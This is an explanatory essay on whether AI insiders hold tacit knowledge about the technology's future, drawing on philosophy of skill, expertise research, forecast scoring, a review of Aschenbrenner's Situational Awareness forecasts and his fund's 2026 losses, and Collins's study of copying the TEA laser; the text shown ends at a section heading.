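# What insiders know about the future of AI, and whether it can be written down

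## What insiders might know, and how forecasts are scored

Insiders in artificial intelligence (AI) often say that they can see where the technology is going in a way no written argument conveys. Insiders here are people who build AI systems, work for the companies that build them, or invest in or raise money for those companies. In a strong version of the claim, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* puts the number of people who see what is coming at a few hundred. A milder version holds only that time inside a laboratory improves a person's judgement about what AI will do next. If the claim is true, legislators and the public have reason to defer to insiders even though they cannot inspect the insiders' reasons, but if it is false, they would be deferring to people who often have a financial stake in the answer. Philosophers, sociologists of science and psychologists have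 worked on parts of the problem. Forecasting researchers have supplied a way to test the claim, which is to have people state probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known.

An insider who says "you would have to be here to understand" could mean several things. She may have private information, such as the result of an unpublished experiment or the abilities of a model that customers will not see for months. She may have skill in building, such as getting a large training run to work where a newcomer would fail. She may have a feel for what will work next, and pick promising ideas from a long list more often than other people do. Or she may have absorbed the opinion of colleagues who all expect the same future.

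Only the skill and the feel are tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. An insider could convey the private information in a sentence or two, but a contract or a commercial motive prevents it. Outsiders learn this information once the company publishes it, so an advantage based on secrets should shrink with every release. Colleagues' opinion is harder to classify. It may carry real information, since colleagues have skills and secrets of their own, or it may just be people repeating one another, and an insider will struggle to tell which. Either way, a poll of the staff could easily record it.

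It matters which of these an insider means, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, someone can accept that building large models takes a lot of unwritten skill and still doubt that the builders know when human-level AI will arrive.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosophical argument about unwritten skill goes back to Gilbert Ryle's lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). Ryle asks what facts a clever chess player knows that would be news to a stupid one. Suppose the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand. The stupid player might still play badly, because he might not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or might think of it and not see how it applies.

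Ryle's opponent, whom he calls the intellectualist, would say that the bad player lacks some further fact, perhaps about when to use each maxim. But applying that fact also takes intelligence, so the player would need another fact about how to apply it, and so on without end. Ryle illustrates this with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a new premise: if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites it, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more premises will not help, because he lacks the ability to reason. Ryle concludes that nobody can define knowing how in terms of knowing that. Philosophers still argue over exactly how to reconstruct his regress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes.

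Ryle says, however, that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. His point is that hearing the statement does not make the listener skilled. Insiders who appeal to experience tend to switch between saying that they cannot tell you what they know and saying that telling you would not enable you to do it, which are different complaints.

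Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the other complaint. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face among thousands without knowing how to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Similarly, Henry Bessemer sold licences for his steelmaking process, but the buyers could not get it to work and sued him. He eventually founded his own steel company, because he could make the process work but had not managed to explain how to others.

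Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's division and argue that knowing how is a species of knowing that. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing that a particular way of moving is a way you could swim. But a non-swimmer can learn this fact when an instructor points at someone swimming, and still be unable to swim. So Stanley and Williamson add that the person must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in the way that someone who can act on it grasps it. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this addition does not solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, thinks Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that most philosophers have sided with Ryle.

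This dispute matters less to the claim about AI than one might expect. Both camps agree that the man at the poolside can hear a true sentence and still be unable to swim. But a forecast, unlike the ability to swim, is a proposition, such as "Human-level AI will arrive before 2030." An insider may be unable to describe how she reached it, but she can state it and give it a probability. Once the outcome is known, a reader can judge the forecast without knowing how she reached it, so scored forecasts can test a claim about knowledge that is supposedly hard to write down.

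### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Polanyi's slogan covers both knowledge that nobody can put into words and knowledge that nobody has bothered to. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has watched physicists struggle to reproduce one another's experiments, distinguishes the two in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. Suppose an engineer knows that one source of training text contains thousands of near-duplicate pages and ruins a model unless she filters it. She could write this down, but she leaves it out of the published paper because space is short or because she assumes that everyone knows it.

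*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, is held physically in the body and brain. Scientists might one day explain how it works, even though the rider cannot. The closest example in AI is probably perceptual. An experienced engineer looks at a loss curve, the graph of a model's error during training, and sees that something is wrong before she can say which feature of the curve made her think so.

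*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes as the community does. Collins's standard example is language, because no written rules cover what fluent speakers will accept next year. He sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit. An AI researcher has some of it when she knows which laboratory's announcements her colleagues quietly discount, or which test results still impress them. She would lose it if she left the field for a year or two.

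People have trouble telling which of these kinds of knowledge they have. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not explain how. The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then asked them about specific incidents, one at a time, and identified a range of cues the nurses were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme that has since spread widely through the profession.

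The interviews showed that a large part of the nurses' ability was relational, though it had looked like the work of a trained eye. So when an AI insider sincerely says that she cannot put what she knows into words, that is weak evidence that the words do not exist. She may only need someone to go through particular cases with her. However, the nurses were judging something definite, and a blood test soon showed whether they were right.

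### When to trust a feel for things

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. He and Klein, a longtime admirer of the intuition of fire commanders, set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. They derive from this view two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement.

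The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, even if the expert cannot name them. The expert must also have had enough time to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, and a fire commander sees many fires. A stock trader has no such public signs to use, since the price would already reflect them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker, for example, involves a lot of luck but still rewards skill, because good bets pay off over many hands.

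Debugging a training run meets both conditions fairly well. The same faults recur, such as sudden spikes in error, numerical overflow and corrupted batches of data. An engineer changes something and often learns within hours whether it helped. The largest runs are an exception because they are expensive and no one does many of them, but engineers learn most of the craft on smaller ones. When an engineer with years of experience says that a run feels wrong, it is worth checking.

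Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive meets neither condition. No society has yet reached human-level AI, so forecasters have no past cases from which to learn the signs that it is near. Feedback on a forecast made today may take five years or thirty, and people may then disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Kahneman and Klein point to Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists made long-range forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the specialists, because the events were too complex to predict.

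Picking research ideas falls in between. The results come back in weeks or months, but the ideas keep changing, so last year's pattern may not hold.

The danger is that one person can do all three jobs. Professionals often have real skill at some tasks and none at neighbouring ones, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". They observe that finance professionals become confident because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, and stay confident because feedback on their long-term failures is late and ambiguous. An engineer who is right about training runs every week is in much the same position if a journalist asks her to predict when an AI milestone will arrive. She won't feel the difference between the two kinds of question either, because subjective confidence depends on how coherent the available information is, not how good it is. Kahneman learned this as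 a young officer in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

An insider who forecasts dates by extrapolating from trends in computing power and test scores, rather than by intuition, can write the extrapolation down, so she can no longer claim special insight. Kahneman and Klein would encourage her to write it down in any case. They cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equally accurate in 65, and the humans were more accurate in 8. When regularities are weak, a formula has the advantage of applying them consistently.

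### Calibration and the Brier score

To find out whether insiders really forecast better, someone has to score them. Two notions do most of the work.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if the events she gives an 80% chance happen roughly 80% of the time. If they happen only half the time, she is overconfident.

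The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Her overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question always gives 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

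Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the forecaster correctly believes that an event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.16 (0.04 the four times in five that the event happens, 0.64 the one time it doesn't). If she exaggerates to 100% to sound decisive, or hedges down to 60%, her expected score worsens to 0.20.

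A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell nobody anything. Imagine ten questions, of which five turn out "yes". Anna says 50% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, and she scores 0.25. Ben says 80% on five of the questions, of which four turn out "yes", and 20% on the other five, of which one does. He is perfectly calibrated too, but he gets a better score, 0.16, because he has separated the likely from the unlikely. If insiders know something, their forecasts ought to have the same kind of advantage.

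The method has limits that matter for AI in particular. It can score only questions whose answers are now known, and the forecasts people care about most will take the longest to resolve. One question is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events that a good forecaster gives an 80% chance still fail to happen about one time in five. Scores can be compared fairly only when people answer the same questions, because anyone can get a good average by choosing easy ones.

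### Choosing between experts

Most readers meet insiders before any score exists. They have to decide whom to believe while lacking the knowledge to judge the matter for themselves. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a version of this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other side;
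- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, which include degrees and other credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who often cannot check their premises. But she can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of expertise, though he warns that polish and quick replies can mislead. An insider who says she cannot put her reasons into words cannot offer this kind of evidence, so she has to rely more on other kinds.

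Established experts award credentials to people who have mastered what those experts believe, so credentials are an indirect form of agreement with them. AI insiders have impressive credentials, but mostly for building things.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. Goldman worries even more about biases that run through a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because second and third opinions then share the same bias. Both concerns apply to AI, where some staff hold shares in their employers and the field depends on investors' expectations.

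Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice can use them because she can sometimes check an answer later that she couldn't have judged when it was given. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on the day will only have to look up. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, the novice can infer that this person knows something without learning how they do it. This makes track records well suited to identifying tacit knowledge. But the record has to be in the right subject. Getting a difficult model to work shows that a team can build models, but its ability to predict when their successors will arrive has to be judged by its record of such predictions.

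Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally have access to such records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for dropping the problem altogether, though it grants that Goldman had good reason not to ask novices to settle the disputed question on their own.

### How much should "soon" move a reader?

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much an insider's statement should change a forecast. Suppose the reader gives a 20% chance that some AI milestone will arrive soon, and then hears an insider say "soon". How much the 20% should change depends on how likely the insider was to say that if it were true, compared with if it were false.

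Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone is near, and insiders say "soon" 90% of the time when it is near and 60% of the time when it is far off. In 100 possible worlds, the milestone is near in 20, and she hears "soon" in 18 of those. It is far off in the other 80, and she hears "soon" in 48 of those. The milestone is therefore near in 18 of the 66 worlds where she hears "soon", so hearing it raises her estimate from 20% to about 27%.

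If insiders instead say "soon" only 20% of the time when it is false, the reader hears it in 18 true worlds and 16 false ones, and her probability rises to about 53%. The insiders recognise the truth equally well in both cases, but here they say "soon" less often when it is false.

There are decent reasons to fear that this false-alarm rate is high. Financial interest is one. Another is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people one hears from are not typical. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers expect fast progress and 700 do not. Half of the believers take jobs at AI companies, and a tenth of the doubters do. The companies then employ 150 believers and 70 doubters, so 68% of their researchers expect fast progress, against 30% of the whole group. Not one of them has yet seen anything confidential. (The numbers are invented, but any tendency of believers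 to join more often will push in this direction.)

Would more insiders help? If each one judged independently, yes, and quickly. Even at the weak rates of 90% and 60%, ten insiders who all said "soon" would take the reader from 20% to about 94%. But Goldman shows that agreement can also be worth nothing. When a second expert, Y, agrees with a first, X, the extra evidence depends on this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

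If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should not change their estimate. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement counts only if he had some chance of catching X's mistake, for instance because he ran his own experiment or seriously tried to refute X's reasons. Ten colleagues who picked up their timelines in the same lunch conversations could therefore leave the reader's estimate at 27%.

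By the same arithmetic, an insider who says "not soon" is worth listening to. At the 90% and 60% rates, insiders say this in 2 of the 20 worlds where the milestone is near and in 32 of the 80 where it is not. A reader who hears it should lower the probability that the milestone is near from 20% to about 6%, a bigger change than "soon" produced. The insider's shares and colleagues also would not have biased her toward saying "not soon".

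## The essay "Situational Awareness" and the fund built on it

In April 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed a young researcher named Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that he disputes this and says he shared only a largely harmless document with three outside researchers. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay in which he wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" could see what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, and that he was one of them. He also founded an investment fund with the same name.

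Aschenbrenner wrote down his predictions, with dates, and then bet a great deal of money on them. Insiders who claim special foresight rarely do either.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Most of the argument in *Situational Awareness* is in its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and looks at three sources of that progress.

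One is computing power. OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much of it to train GPT-4, released in 2023, as to train GPT-2, released in 2019. Over a longer period, the computing power used for leading systems has roughly tripled each year.

Better algorithms are another source of progress. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing, Aschenbrenner counts it as equal to a computer ten times the size. He calls the combined total of hardware and algorithmic gains "effective compute". In image recognition, algorithms became more efficient by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain.

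He calls the last source "unhobbling", meaning the removal of handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model does much better at mathematics if it can work through a problem step by step instead of answering immediately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's underlying model could do 5% of a set of practical tasks by itself and nearly 40% after further training and with better tools. Aschenbrenner admits that he cannot put these gains on the same scale as the others.

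Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and in his comparison the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of about the same size by the end of 2027. He thinks such a jump from the high-school level would plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

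Computing power and algorithms, each growing by half an order of magnitude a year for four years, together give four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He seems to get there by using the higher of his two figures for computing power, which he calls plausible, rather than the lower one, which he calls very likely.

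His confidence also changes over the chapter. At the start he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and near the end he says "we are on course" for it, although he immediately adds that the error bars are large. He never gives a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his most important forecast.

### Which parts only an insider could know

The growth rates in the essay are public, and Aschenbrenner takes most of them from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its data. A careful outsider could have extrapolated the same trends. He says the essay uses only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

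Private information matters where the trends in AI progress might stop. Companies were running out of internet text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while one large public collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Reusing the same text helps less and less. Continued progress therefore depended on whether the laboratories had found a way around the shortage, and they were not publishing their results.

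Aschenbrenner does not claim to know those results. He reports that insiders seemed "very bullish" and quotes a podcast in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that data would not be a blocker. This is weak evidence, because someone in Amodei's position would probably sound optimistic either way.

Aschenbrenner fills the remaining gaps with tacit judgement. He expects the laboratories to solve the data problem partly because, in his experience of deep learning, "some version of the obvious and simple thing just works" after many failed attempts. He tries to put this researcher's feel for the field into words with an analogy to how a student works through a dense textbook. He relies on judgement again when he converts effective compute into ability. No graph plots whether a model can do the work of an AI researcher, so someone could accept every growth rate in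 the chapter and still think that another factor of 100,000 in effective compute would produce only a much better chatbot.

Some of this feel may be the opinion of his circle. He thanks researchers from several AI companies for "formative discussions", and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations that relied on lots of speculation. If the few hundred people formed their views by talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a few hundred independent judges.

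Aschenbrenner does not credit these people with secret or inexpressible knowledge, which is strange given how readers have used the essay. He says others called them crazy, but "they trusted the trendlines". He even says that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" for anyone who steps back and looks at the trends. On this account, the insiders' advantage was that they trusted trends anyone could have looked at.

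One of Aschenbrenner's own examples supports this reading. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a test of high-school competition problems. The best model reached about 50%, above the top of their range. The median machine-learning researcher had been more pessimistic than the forecasters, so working in the field did not give the typical researcher the foresight that Aschenbrenner attributes to a few hundred people. Since nobody listed those people in advance, it is hard to tell who had foresight and who just happened to be optimistic during a decade when optimists were right.

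### The dated claims in late 2026

Many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have dates, several of which have now passed. The figures for computing clusters, the large groups of chips on which companies train their models, come from a later chapter of the essay, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. They are in units of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when he wrote.

| Claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
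|---|---|---|
| AI systems outpace many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Right about exams and many short tasks; too vague to score beyond that |
| The largest cluster equals about 1 million H100s and draws about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Right |
| A big technology company has AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Unsettled |
| AI can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | End of 2027 | Not met, but not yet due |
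| The largest cluster draws about 10 gigawatts | About 2028 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of the decade | Not yet due |
| The largest cluster draws about 100 gigawatts, over 20% of US electricity production | About 2030 | Not yet due |

The cluster forecast is the most impressive. The largest sites in 2026 have around 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, which do about as much computing as a million H100s and draw roughly 900 megawatts. But data centres take years to plan, so Aschenbrenner was partly relying on existing construction plans, and he could already point to a one-gigawatt campus that Amazon had bought. Epoch AI later estimated, with newer data, that a data centre of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had calculated, so he may have been too cautious on this point.

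He described his revenue forecast as a naive extrapolation. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling every six months, and he assumed that some company would reach a rate of $10 billion a year in early 2025. Three more doublings give $80 billion by the middle of 2026, so $100 billion was slightly early even on his own assumptions. He had companies like Google and Microsoft in mind, but some of the growth went to Anthropic. Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach $54.7 billion for the whole of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. His forecast was at least the right order of magnitude.

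Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was about the effect of secrecy. He expected companies to stop publishing their best methods, and thought this would make it much harder for open models, which anyone can download, to compete. Open models have stayed closer to the leading models than he expected. This suggests that the laboratories' unpublished knowledge doesn't give them a large and lasting advantage, perhaps because outsiders rediscover or obtain it fairly quickly.

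*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of the essay, finds his forecasts with specific dates more convincing for computing and energy than for politics, where he expected a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. This roughly fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since growth in computing power has been regular for over a decade and political coalitions have not.

The most important forecast is still unresolved. In late 2026, AI systems write much of the code at the companies that build them, but people still direct the research. Aschenbrenner has not become more cautious. In an investor letter dated 24 November 2026, described in Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, he predicts superintelligence in 2028.

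### From $100 million to $30 billion, and back to $10 billion

Aschenbrenner ended his chapter on clusters by hinting to investors that people with situational awareness had bought AI shares much earlier than the reader, and that the market was still not close to reflecting what was coming. This claim differs from the rest of the essay because, to profit from it, he had to be right both about AI and about other investors being wrong.

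He had never invested professionally. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'*, citing the *New York Times*, puts the fund's starting money at $100 million, but Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, says hundreds of millions. The backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. By 2025 he controlled over $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

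The fund bet on companies that supply AI with chips, memory, data centres and power. It also bet against makers of business software, because Aschenbrenner thought AI would reduce their profits. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that the fund gained 270% after fees from January to May 2026. By the end of June the gain for the year was 439%. These figures imply that the fund grew by about 46% in June alone (5.39 ÷ 3.70 = 1.46), a sign of how much risk it was taking.

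AI shares fell in July, and the fund had bought many of its AI shares with borrowed money. Its lenders, which included Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, asked for money it could not easily raise. On 30 July it sold Citadel, a much larger rival, most of its public portfolio at a discount. In a letter quoted by Sen and Saini, reporting for Reuters, Aschenbrenner told investors that the portfolio had lost 67% in the month. "We let you down this month," he wrote. Days earlier, he had invited them to add money by 1 August.

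Borrowing magnifies a fund's losses. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares. If the shares fall 17%, it loses $68, while a fund with $100 and no debt would lose $17. The borrowing fund has $32 of its own money left and still owes $300. Its shares, now worth $332, are more than ten times its own money, so another fall of 10% would leave it with nothing. Lenders see this risk and demand repayment, which forces the fund to sell into a falling market.

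It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner borrowed that much. Noqta's *Citadel Buys Out Aschenbrenner's $20B AI Fund* (2026) puts the ratio at "nearly 4x", but Noqta is a minor outlet, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the others because four times $30 billion of capital would be $120 billion of holdings, far more than anyone has reported. The ratio may describe only part of the portfolio.

Reports of the fund's size also differ. Entrepreneur says it fell from $30 billion at the start of July to about $8 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the *Financial Times*, says it managed more than $20 billion before the crisis and more than $10 billion in November. Others give a peak of $45 billion, with about $10 billion left. The first two accounts are roughly consistent with the reported 67% loss, since a fund left with $8 billion after such a loss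 would have started with about $24 billion, and one left with $10 billion would have started with about $30 billion. The same loss from $45 billion would have left about $15 billion, but the $45 billion may include borrowed money, or investors may have withdrawn some of their money.

Most of what remains is in private companies, which means that July destroyed nearly everything the fund had in the stock market.

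Even so, the fund was ahead for the year. Someone with $100 in it on 1 January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $178 at the end of July, a gain of 78%. The fund then recovered slightly, and by the end of September it was down 65% for the quarter but up 88.5% for the year. Someone who had joined on 1 July, backing the same man and the same ideas about AI, would have had $35 left out of $100.

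The fund stopped borrowing after July, but it soon bought similar shares again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September the fund held over $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud-computing company whose shares fell 58% in October. That figure comes from a filing that covers only one day, so the fund may have sold before the fall. In November Aschenbrenner was talking to banks and investors about borrowing again.

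### What a fortune can prove

The returns divided people long before July. Fortune (2025) reported that some saw Aschenbrenner as a rare genius, while others, including several former OpenAI colleagues, saw "a lucky novice with no finance track record". A gain of 439% in six months does not settle the disagreement, because a person who knew nothing special about AI could have made a similar gain by borrowing heavily to buy AI shares during a boom. The fair comparison is with a plain fund of semiconductor shares bought with the same amount of borrowed money.

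Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how weak the gain is as evidence of insight. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 investors who bet heavily on AI understand its future better than the market does. In a boom, 60% of them make a fortune, and so do 30% of the other 900. That produces 60 rich investors with insight and 270 without it, so learning that one of these investors got rich should raise the probability that he has insight from 10% to about 18%. These numbers are made up, but borrowing makes investors without insight more likely to get rich in a boom too, which weakens the evidence. Newspapers also write about the investors who got rich, so the reader was always going to hear about one of them.

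The July loss is weak evidence for similar reasons. Loans like these can ruin an investor who understands AI perfectly, because lenders will not wait for him to be proved right. Some of July's prices also had little to do with AI. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, describes a substantial rally once Citadel took over the positions, because the market no longer had to absorb forced sales. Inexperience was not the whole problem either, since Jane Street, one of the world's most successful trading firms, lost roughly $15 billion in the same month, according to Fortune (2026).

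The Decoder writes that Aschenbrenner may have been right about AI and wrong about the financing. Companies are building the chips, data centres and power plants he predicted, and some of the shares he had to sell recovered soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner largely agrees and blames the borrowing.

This is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it understates the fund's mistakes. The fund's bet against software companies, which was a judgement about how AI would affect other businesses, also lost money. Investors sold even though the build-out happened, partly because they doubted that it would pay for itself. And if the fund kept its September positions through October, it lost heavily again, without any loans. About two-thirds of the reported value was in call options, though, which magnify gains and losses much as loans do. Bad timing counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that the market was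 underestimating AI, because such a claim depends on some view of when the market will catch up.

The best evidence in his favour is the fund's quieter investment in Anthropic. The fund bought in during February 2025, when the company was worth a little over $60 billion, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO*. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the offer price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than twenty times as much. The fund kept its stake through the crisis, and that stake is now worth about $5 billion.

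But an outsider cannot tell how much of the profit on the Anthropic stake came from reading trends well, how much from knowing the right people, and how much from having the chance to invest. Most people could not have bought shares in Anthropic in 2025, however well they understood AI. wallstreetONLINE also notes that Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, and relays advice that he get any trade in Anthropic's shares approved in advance. It does not accuse him of misusing information.

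The November letter contains a forecast, which will be easier to judge. IBTimes UK reports that the fund expects Anthropic's revenue to be running at $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more restrictive assumptions. Analysts expect $130 billion for 2027, but that is a total for the whole year, not a rate at the end of it. If revenue grew smoothly between the analysts' figures for 2026 and 2027, it would be running at a little under $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. The fund's lower figure is about twice that, and its higher one about six times. Anyone will be able to check in early 2028 which forecast was closer, regardless of what has happened to the fund.

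## Laboratories that tried to copy a laser from published papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. Physicists had been trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electric current tended to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form, and their device worked at atmospheric pressure. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days.

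Harry Collins, the sociologist whose three kinds of tacit knowledge came up earlier, followed British attempts to build the laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes how he found seven laboratories in the summer of 1971 by asking each one who else was building it. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

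Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. The first attempt after a visit often failed, and more visits and calls followed. Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

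Physicists kept some of what the readers lacked secret. Universities competed, and physicists who seemed open would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Physicists published the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. So the failures had at least two causes, secrecy and tacit knowledge, and we cannot tell from the interviews how much each contributed.

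Collins also admits he cannot prove that nobody could ever build the laser from papers alone. A physicist who gets stuck will usually phone somebody, so few laboratories probably persisted for long with only the literature. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, which suggests that a good team could have reinvented the device.

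### Why the builders could not list what was missing

Suppose that the Canadians had wanted to publish everything. They still would not have known what to include.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a circuit diagram that shows a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart the two should be. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would make a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but one with only the diagram would naturally leave such a heavy object on the bench and run a longer wire to it. The longer wire has more inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current more strongly, which is enough to stop the laser working. The diagram was correct, but whoever drew it may never have imagined that anyone would put the capacitor on the bench.

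The builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A visiting Canadian noticed its effect only because of his previous experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the other British group.

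A list that was sure to include everything important would have to give the length of every wire and the make of every part, and most of it would be useless. In a later paper Collins calls this problem "mismatched salience". An experiment has an indefinite number of features that might matter, and the builder and the copier pay attention to different ones, so the builder doesn't know what to tell the copier, who doesn't know what to ask.

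As the field matured, physicists wrote more of this down. Collins mentions one unusually detailed article with scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to build a laser from it first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

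### The Russian sapphire

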